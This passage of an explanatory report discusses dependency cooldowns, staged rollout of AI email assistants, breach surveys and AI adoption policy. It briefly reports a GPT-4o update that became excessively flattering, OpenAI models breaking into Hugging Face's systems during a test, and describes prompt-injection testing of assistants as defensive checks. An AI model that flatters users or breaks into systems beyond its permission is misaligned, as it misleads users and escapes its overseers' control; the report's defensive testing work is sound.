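Some attacks last longer. William Woodruff, whose November 2025 article did much to popularise waiting periods, examined ten prominent attacks. Eight lasted less than a week, and a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one. His sample is small, and every such list leaves out attacks that nobody has found, so the figures support a short wait only against common, easily noticed attacks. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that waiting does little against a backdoor that stays dormant or a developer who sabotages his own package.

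### If everyone waited

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026), Cal Paterson argues that people who wait to update rely on others to install a bad release first, suffer the attack and raise the alarm. A related objection in *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) is that Woodruff's figures come from a period when few people waited. If everyone waited, attacks might take a week longer to discover and the benefit would disappear.

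In *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, Brockmeier (2026) recounts Woodruff's reply that security companies and registry staff look for malicious releases whether or not anyone installs them. The companies compete to find malware first, so they have no reason to wait. Woodruff also doubted that everybody would ever adopt the practice.

The 2026 cases support each side in part. Three security companies caught the tampered Agent Framework, which fits Woodruff's account, but LiteLLM's March attack was discovered because a user installed the compromised version. Scanners are good at catching code that steals passwords as soon as it runs. They have less evidence to work with if the code does nothing for a fortnight, and Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) warns that attackers may adapt by adding such delays as waiting to update becomes normal.

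Paterson proposes instead that the registries hold every new release for a few days while scanners examine it. This would protect people who never set a waiting period and would warn a package's real authors about a release they had not made. The registries would also need a fast route for urgent fixes, and attackers would try to use it. PyPI had announced no such plan by April 2026. The objection is a good reason to change the registries, but it gives one firm little reason to install every release immediately, because its 1,000 staff would add almost nothing to the chance of discovering an attack.

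### Comparing the two risks

A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that criminals have tampered with 1 release in 10,000, and that somebody catches 80% of those within seven days. By waiting a week, the firm avoids a risk of:

0.0001 × 0.80 = 0.00008, or 0.008%

Now suppose that the release closes a hole, and that each day there is a 0.1% chance of an attacker exploiting it against the firm. Over a week, the chance of at least one successful attack is:

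1 − 0.999^7 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

Waiting would add nearly 90 times as much risk as it removed, so the firm should install the fix at once. The two risks would be equal if the daily chance of exploitation were about 1 in 87,500. A tampered package may do more harm than the unpatched flaw, because it can steal every key on a programmer's computer. If it did ten times as much harm, the risks would be equal at a daily chance of about 1 in 8,750, and the firm should still install this fix immediately.

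Some fixes fall between urgent and irrelevant. Suppose that 70% of tampered releases come to light on the first day and a further 10% during the rest of the week. The table adds the remaining risk from tampering to the risk from the open hole:

| Daily chance of exploitation | Install at once | Wait one day | Wait seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known hole | 0.010% | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| 0.001% | 0.010% | 0.004% | 0.009% |
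| 0.1% | 0.010% | 0.103% | 0.700% |

For a minor hole, one day is the best of the three choices. A firm that doesn't want to estimate probabilities can use the triage answers instead. If outsiders can reach the hole and the tool has access to valuable data, the hole belongs in the bottom row.

The risk from a single ordinary release is tiny, but a firm installs many. If its programmers installed 500 releases a year as soon as they appeared, the chance of installing at least one tampered release would be about 4.9%. Waiting a week before installing each release would lower that chance to about 1%, and the delay would do almost no harm if the releases fixed nothing urgent.

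An exception for security fixes works only if someone identifies the release as a security fix. Dependabot proposes a security update without delay, but only once an advisory exists. If a supplier fixes a vulnerability without publishing an advisory, Dependabot delays the release like any other. The person who reads the firm's vendor notices should therefore watch for advisories and also check release notes for security fixes.

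The programmer should also confirm the fix somewhere other than the registry, since an attacker can describe a malicious release as urgent. LiteLLM's version 1.82.8 in March had no matching release on the project's GitHub page, which was a warning sign. But in October the attacker used the accounts of LiteLLM's own engineers to trigger and approve the release, so an official-looking record was weak evidence that the release was safe. After confirming the fix, the programmer can override the wait for that one package and keep it for the rest.

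Neglect delays updates much longer than any deliberate wait. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long projects took to adopt security releases of Java packages. The median was 110.6 days for projects with no sign of the update tool Dependabot, and 10.4 days for those whose developers had set it to propose every new version. Developers who configure such a tool may also be more careful in other ways, so the tool may not explain the whole difference. Still, a firm that waits seven days and then reliably updates will be far ahead of one with no policy. *YUL* (2026) notes that update tools check the shared copy of a project on a schedule, so a programmer can still run an old package on her own computer before the tool has checked it.

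Some tampered packages will get through even if the firm waits before updating, so it should limit what they can steal. The Agent Framework malware copied stored access tokens and requested new ones from cloud services. In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends installing from an internal store of approved versions, using credentials that expire within an hour, and blocking connections to unapproved addresses. Anyone who has installed a tampered version must replace every credential the computer could access, because returning to the old version does not stop an attacker from using stolen keys.

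### When the vendor changes the model

A waiting period does not work for a hosted assistant, because the vendor replaces the model on its own servers. Companies that build their own software on a model, however, can often request a dated version, which stays the same until the vendor retires it. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give those customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

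Buyers of a finished assistant usually have less control over when it changes. They may be able to pick a model by name, but the vendor can change the model without changing the name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name. It began to reverse the update three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. On the day it launched GPT-5 that August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu for ordinary subscribers, then restored it for paying users after complaints.

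The example firm should ask its vendor for 30 days' notice and a period when both the old and new versions are available. If the vendor refuses, the firm has to detect changes itself. If the vendor records the model version in the logs, the firm can check it every day. It can also run the same 20 tasks and 20 attacks each week in the isolated copy. The results will vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, but a sharp shift is a reason to ask the vendor what happened.

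Keeping an old model indefinitely is not safe either, because newer ones have generally become better at resisting prompt injection. But a new model can improve in one respect and get worse in another, as Opus 5.5 did when tested without its usual safeguards. The firm therefore repeats the parts of the admission test that depend most on the model:

- every attack that has ever succeeded against the assistant
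- 60 new injections through the mailbox
- 50 ordinary tasks, to check that the assistant still does its work
- one attempt at each forbidden action, in case the new model finds a route that the old one never tried.

A script can finish this in a day. Meanwhile, the assistant returns to an earlier stage of the rollout, so a user has to approve each reminder again. It had been allowed to send reminders without approval because the old model had produced 3,000 clean ones, and 250 users would need another three weeks to collect as many from the new model.

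If the vendor updated the model every month, those users would spend most of their time approving reminders and would soon stop reading them. A reasonable compromise is to ask for the full 3,000 after a move to a new model and 300 after an update to the same one. Reaching 300 takes about two working days, and that number is enough for reminders that follow a fixed template, but not for actions that could do more harm.

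### Features that arrive switched on

A vendor can also expand what a tool does by changing a default, as Anthropic did with auto mode in Claude Code. Some default changes make customers safer, as Dependabot's three-day wait probably does. The firm still needs to know about these changes, because an approval it gave under the old settings may not cover the new ones.

If the sign-in system lets only an administrator grant new permissions, a connector that starts requesting permission to edit files will fail until someone reviews the request. This does not help with a feature that uses permissions the tool already has, such as automatic replies in an assistant that can already send mail. For those features, the administrator should turn on any setting that keeps new features off, save a copy of the tool's settings, and compare it with the current settings every week.

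When the comparison shows a new feature, the administrator turns it off and searches the logs for any use since it appeared. The tool's owner then decides whether to test it. If the vendor provides no off switch, the firm can remove a permission the feature needs. For example, if the mail system blocks the assistant's messages to outsiders, an unwanted automatic reply cannot leave the firm. If no such block is possible and the worst outcome would be intolerable, the firm should disconnect the data the feature can reach, even if it loses other useful functions.

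## Weighing the costs of caution against the evidence that it works

Testing the assistant and introducing it in stages takes staff time and delays its benefits, so the example firm's managers could reasonably ask whether these steps reduce harm. The evidence that they do is indirect, because none of the 2025 and 2026 surveys and studies considered here compares organisations that introduced AI tools quickly with similar ones that did so slowly.

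Comparing incidents at fast and slow adopters would be hard. Cautious organisations often have more security staff, who notice more incidents, so they could report more trouble than careless ones. Serious incidents are also rare. If 2% of fast adopters and 1% of slow adopters had one each year, researchers would need about 2,300 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Without a study of that size, the firm has to rely on breach surveys and on what happened with ordinary software.

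### Gradual releases of ordinary software

Software companies have released new versions gradually for years. In canary testing, a small share of users gets the new version while developers compare it with the old one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a method that found bugs and slowdowns at Netflix before they reached everyone. It compares the full range of results as well as the averages, so it can detect a version that is much slower for only a few users. It also lets software check the results continuously, which would cause too many false alarms with an ordinary statistical test that stopped at the first bad result.

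Starting with a small group of users limits the damage from faults as well as revealing them. *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) models a process in which a failure at any stage sends the software back to its developers. In this model, an early failure causes less downtime because fewer people depend on the new version. But the model also includes a case in which staging would risk more downtime than a direct release, so gradual release is not always better.

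The choice of what to measure at each stage also matters. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) recommends tracking software performance and users' core activity, whereas an ordinary comparison of two designs tracks how much people use the new feature. The example firm could easily make the mistake of widening access because the pilot users like the assistant, even though their approval is little evidence that it is safe.

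These results may not carry over fully to AI. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly studied gradual release for models whose input data change over time. If the firm compares two versions of its assistant in the last month of the financial year, a change in the emails could look like a change in the model. A more serious difference is that Netflix can measure a slowdown within minutes, but an assistant that leaks a contract may appear to work normally.

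### The CrowdStrike update

A failure outside AI shows how much damage can follow when an update is released without a limited first stage. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its Falcon software on Windows computers around the world. The update crashed computers by making the program try to read a 21st piece of data when it had only 20. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

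If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company had checked the update with automated software, but that software was also faulty. Earlier updates of the same type had worked only because none of them relied on the 21st item.

Customers could choose to run an older version of Falcon, but that setting did not cover this type of update, so cautious customers received it at the same time as everyone else. CrowdStrike sent such updates to everyone at once because they helped Falcon recognise new attacks. It now releases them in stages and gives customers some control over the timing. A firm that relies on a vendor's delay setting should ask which kinds of change it covers.

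The case is strong evidence for staging when a failure is obvious, but weaker evidence for staging an AI assistant, because 85,000 people might use an assistant that leaks information for an hour without noticing. The example firm therefore attacks its own pilot instead of waiting for complaints.

### What breach surveys can show

The Ponemon Institute surveyed 602 organisations that had each suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, and IBM (2026) sponsored the survey and analysed the results. About one in five organisations reported an incident involving an AI model or application. According to Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026), 92% of these organisations lacked proper access controls on their AI systems, such as multifactor authentication.

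The 92% means little without a comparison, because most organisations in the survey lacked these controls. Only two in five applied access controls to their AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, the results for every 1,000 organisations would look like this:

| | AI incident | No AI incident | Share with an AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access controls | 184 | 416 | 31% |
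| Access controls | 16 | 384 | 4% |

The gap is still large, but only about ten organisations in the actual sample had both access controls and an AI incident. An organisation that has just had an incident is also more likely to discover that its controls were inadequate. Organisations with good controls may have better security in general, or may use less AI. Because the survey includes only organisations that had a breach, it leaves out any whose controls prevented one.

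The previous year's survey has the same problems with even fewer cases. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of 600 breached organisations had breaches of AI models or applications, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls, so about two had them. IBM sells security software, so it benefits if customers conclude that they need more controls. The figures give some support to limiting what an AI tool can access, but neither measures the speed of adoption, so they cannot show whether an eight-week pilot is safer than a two-week one.

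The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) includes organisations that had no breach. The research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. The survey found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools. Among businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for it and 31% had no plans to introduce any.

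The survey also shows how a simple correlation can mislead. Among large businesses, 90% had two-factor authentication, compared with 43% of micro businesses, which have fewer than ten staff. Yet 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 42% of micro businesses. Large businesses report more because they have more accounts to attack and more people looking for attacks, not because two-factor authentication attracts criminals.

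### The price of waiting

The loss from a delay depends on how much the assistant would have helped. Mosk cites three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with nearly 5,000 software developers, in which an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about a quarter. Most of the gain went to junior developers.

More activity doesn't always lead to more finished work. MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reported on research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. People still have to review, combine and release the code, and that work can become the bottleneck. But in Mosk's own study, companies disclosed many more flaws and still fixed them as quickly as before. None of this research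 measured an email assistant, so the example firm should use its pilot to find out how much time staff save and what they do with it.

A rough calculation can then show whether staging is worthwhile. Suppose 50 people have the assistant for the first four weeks and 250 for the next four, instead of all 1,000 from the start. Staff lose 6,800 of a possible 8,000 user-weeks. If the assistant saves each user half an hour a week, and an hour is worth £30, the delay costs £102,000. If only a sixth of the saved time turns into useful output, roughly the ratio between Demirer's two figures, the delay costs £17,000.

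Staging also cuts exposure during those eight weeks by 85%. If losses are proportional to exposure, it prevents 85% of the loss from an incident. Dividing the cost of the delay by the loss prevented gives the chance of an incident above which staging pays for itself:

| Loss if all 1,000 staff have the assistant | Delay costs £102,000 | Delay costs £17,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
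| £200,000 | Above 60% | Above 10% |
| £2 million | Above 6% | Above 1% |
| £20 million | Above 0.6% | Above 0.1% |

The savings and losses in the table are illustrative, but they show that the case for staging depends mainly on rare, expensive incidents. Survey estimates of what an incident costs vary widely. The average breach in IBM's survey cost $4.99 million. In the UK survey, medium and large businesses reported a median cost of £30 for their most disruptive breach or attack, and the 95th percentile was £10,000. The UK figures include attempts that did no harm, such as phishing emails that nobody answered, while IBM's figure covers only organisations that had a data breach and is an average, which a few huge losses can raise.

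The firm should therefore choose a row in the table based on the worst outcome it identified before admitting the tool. An assistant that can read client contracts probably belongs in one of the lower rows. Delaying a tool that summarises public web pages for eight weeks would be a waste, because it belongs in the top row.

Staff time costs less than the delay in this example. The firm would spend four hours a week reading and about ten reviewing alerts, or some 730 hours a year, which is less than half of one full-time job. It would need to do most of that work however quickly it introduced the assistant. The staged plan adds reviews between steps, such as checking 300 proposed actions, which takes ten hours at two minutes each.

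### Staff who use other tools

People who have to wait for an approved assistant may use an unapproved one. Verizon's *Vulnerability Exploitation Top Breach Entry Point, 2026 Industry-Wide DBIR Finds* (2026) reported that the share of employees who regularly use AI tools had risen from 15% to 45% in a year. The announcement gives this figure under a heading about unapproved AI, but the full report, as quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), counted use that was "authorized or not".

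The share of users who reach AI services through non-corporate accounts on work devices is a better measure of unapproved use. It was 67%, slightly lower than the year before, according to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. If that share also applies to regular users, about 30% of all employees, or 300 people at the example firm, regularly use AI through such accounts. People using these accounts commonly give the services source code, images and structured data.

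Verizon sells network and security services. Its figures on AI use cover work devices but not personal phones, and organisations that monitor their devices may differ from those that don't. The data end in November 2025, and use has probably changed since then.

Unapproved AI played a part in 43% of security incidents in the 2026 edition of IBM's survey, more than double the previous share, which suggests a growing problem. Every organisation in the survey had suffered a breach, and an unapproved tool can be present in an incident without causing it, so the figure does not mean that 43% of organisations had a breach because of unapproved AI.

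Evidence that bans increase unapproved use is thin. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre thought that limited access encouraged it in some public bodies, but this was a judgement and not based on measuring use before and after a ban. Verizon's figure for non-corporate accounts fell slightly, perhaps because employers provided approved accounts and staff switched to them, but Verizon did not test that explanation. The effect of a ban is also hard to measure because staff may move to their phones. The firm's network records would then show less use, and managers might think the ban had worked.

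The example firm can avoid much of this problem by staging what the AI can access instead of holding back the whole tool. On the first day, it can give all 1,000 staff an approved chatbot that has no connectors and cannot send anything, with clear rules on what they may paste into it. The assistant that reads mailboxes still goes to 50 people first. An employee can still paste a confidential contract into the chatbot, but the firm has an agreement with the vendor and can keep logs, which it cannot do when staff use personal accounts.

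### The argument for faster adoption

The best case for moving faster comes from cyber defence. Attackers already use AI, and many organisations repair their systems too slowly. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, more than with any other method. In 2025, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws affecting them on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The median repair time rose from 32 days to 43, TechTarget reported. In guidance published in May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that organisations that do not improve their defences will remain vulnerable to attackers using AI.

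Mosk's study of Project Glasswing provides the best evidence that early access helps defenders. Companies with access to Claude Mythos Preview disclosed about 150% more high-impact flaws relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. The risk that one of their flaws was already under attack on the day it became public dropped by roughly 70% relative to Chinese firms and roughly 60% relative to large firms elsewhere.

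Outside researchers who had focused on the companies with access reported 57% fewer flaws in those companies' products and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' code. If criminals shifted their attention in the same way, late adopters would become easier targets, though that is speculation.

IBM adds that organisations using AI and automation in their security work had breach costs almost $2 million lower on average. This is weaker evidence because these organisations may also have larger security teams and better systems, and because IBM sells such tools.

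The main reply is that defensive tools often need little power to act. A model can search the firm's code for flaws or rank overdue updates without being able to send an email or change a server. The firm can introduce such a tool within days, as long as it limits what the tool can read and checks its findings. In addition, the Glasswing companies make software and have engineers who can repair it. A firm that takes 43 days to install a fix would gain little from a longer list of flaws until it installs fixes faster.

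In its May guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate similarly warned that finding vulnerabilities does not by itself improve security. It recommended limiting autonomous actions to narrow, reversible ones that people have approved in advance. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, the Directorate (2026) called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders but still advised starting with lower-risk uses. The need for faster defence is a good reason to start early with a scanner, but not to connect an email assistant to 1,000 mailboxes at once.

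### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The Five Eyes agencies would limit agents to low-risk tasks. The best argument for this is that an organisation can control how much harm a successful prompt injection could do, even though it cannot rule one out.

One objection to starting with low-risk work is that it is often the least valuable. An assistant becomes much more useful once it can read private mail, deal with customers and change records. A firm that allows only trivial tasks may pay to buy and test the tool and get almost nothing back. Meanwhile, its competitors may learn to use agents for more valuable work.

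A firm can be cautious and still keep some of the benefit by dividing valuable work into safer and riskier actions, such as drafting an email and sending it. Suppose an employee takes six minutes to answer a customer's email. If the assistant writes a draft and she checks it in one minute, the firm saves five minutes instead of the six it would save by letting the assistant send the reply, and the assistant can't send a false promise without review. The saving is smaller if she also has to look up the facts, and the protection weakens if she stops reading carefully, as Anthropic's testers did after many approval requests.

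Some valuable uses can't be divided this way. An agent that pays suppliers without human checks could save a great deal of time, and a firm that refuses to use one gives up that saving. The agencies answer that a single fraud could lose the firm more money than the saved time is worth. This is persuasive for payments but less so for tasks whose mistakes the firm can undo. In its July advice, the Directorate allows for this difference by expecting organisations to expand agents' autonomy and access as they gain confidence. A firm could treat "low-risk only" as a strict rule for irreversible actions and as a starting point for the rest.

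### Blocking AI browsers

In December 2025, Gartner advised organisations to block AI browsers for now. An AI browser reads untrusted pages while the user is signed in to email, banking and work systems, and it can send data to any site it visits. An organisation can disconnect a mailbox from an ordinary assistant, but much of the purpose of an AI browser is to have access to the user's accounts. Vendors' record of fixing flaws also favours a block, since only Google had fixed every flaw that Zenity reported in its tests of AI browser tools.

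Supporters of these browsers can point to rapid progress, such as Claude Opus 5 resisting every attack in Anthropic's browser tests. A ban may also lead staff to use the browsers on personal laptops, where the firm has no controls. But better resistance to injection would not have prevented the coding flaw in Claude for Chrome. A ban is also easier to reverse than a leak.

For the example firm, a temporary block is reasonable on computers that handle client data. It could still let a few people use an AI browser for research on public websites, in a separate profile with no work accounts signed in. The firm should find out why staff want the browser. If most of them want help filling in one supplier's web form, it may be able to solve that problem another way. It should review the block every three months, checking whether the vendor has fixed the reported flaws and whether administrators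 can now restrict which sites the agent may use.

### A small organisation with no security team

A charity or firm with 12 staff cannot spend 14 hours a week on an assistant, and it may not have anyone whose job is security. In the UK survey, only 3% of the people responsible for security at micro businesses worked specifically in IT. Most were owners, chief executives or other managers. About 44% of micro businesses and 64% of small ones had an outside security provider, which may be able to do some of the work below. The hours are estimates for one assistant with one or two connectors.

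| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| List the AI tools staff already use, from sign-in records, card statements and a conversation with each person | 1 |
| Choose one tool on a business plan and turn on two-factor authentication for everyone | 2 |
| Switch off outside messages and every connector the task does not need | 1.5 |
| Use a test account to try each forbidden action and, if the vendor allows it, ten harmless hidden instructions | 1.5 |
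| Write one page on what staff may not paste in and whom to tell about a problem, then practise revoking the tool's access | 2 |
| **Total before use** | **8** |
| Each month: read the vendor's notices and the national agency's alerts | 1 |
| Each month: check settings, connectors and the accounts of people who have left | 1 |

The first year takes about 32 hours, or £960 at £30 an hour. Two people, one of whom deals with strangers' emails, should use the tool for a month before everyone gets it. The organisation can leave out severity scores, model-based monitors and statistical thresholds. If it cannot keep useful logs, it should require a person to approve every action that changes or sends anything.

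A small organisation should also let ordinary software update automatically. Only 34% of businesses in the UK survey had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days, so a small organisation is more likely to suffer from a forgotten update than from one it installed too soon. However, a business that writes its own software should set a short waiting period for new packages.

Choosing a simpler product will often protect a small organisation better than adding checks to a complicated one. A chatbot with no access to the mailbox needs much less supervision, and many small organisations will get most of what they want from it. Buyers also need to be willing to refuse a product. One medium-sized wholesaler told the UK researchers that it had adopted a new customer-records system without multifactor authentication, even though its security contact had raised the problem beforehand.
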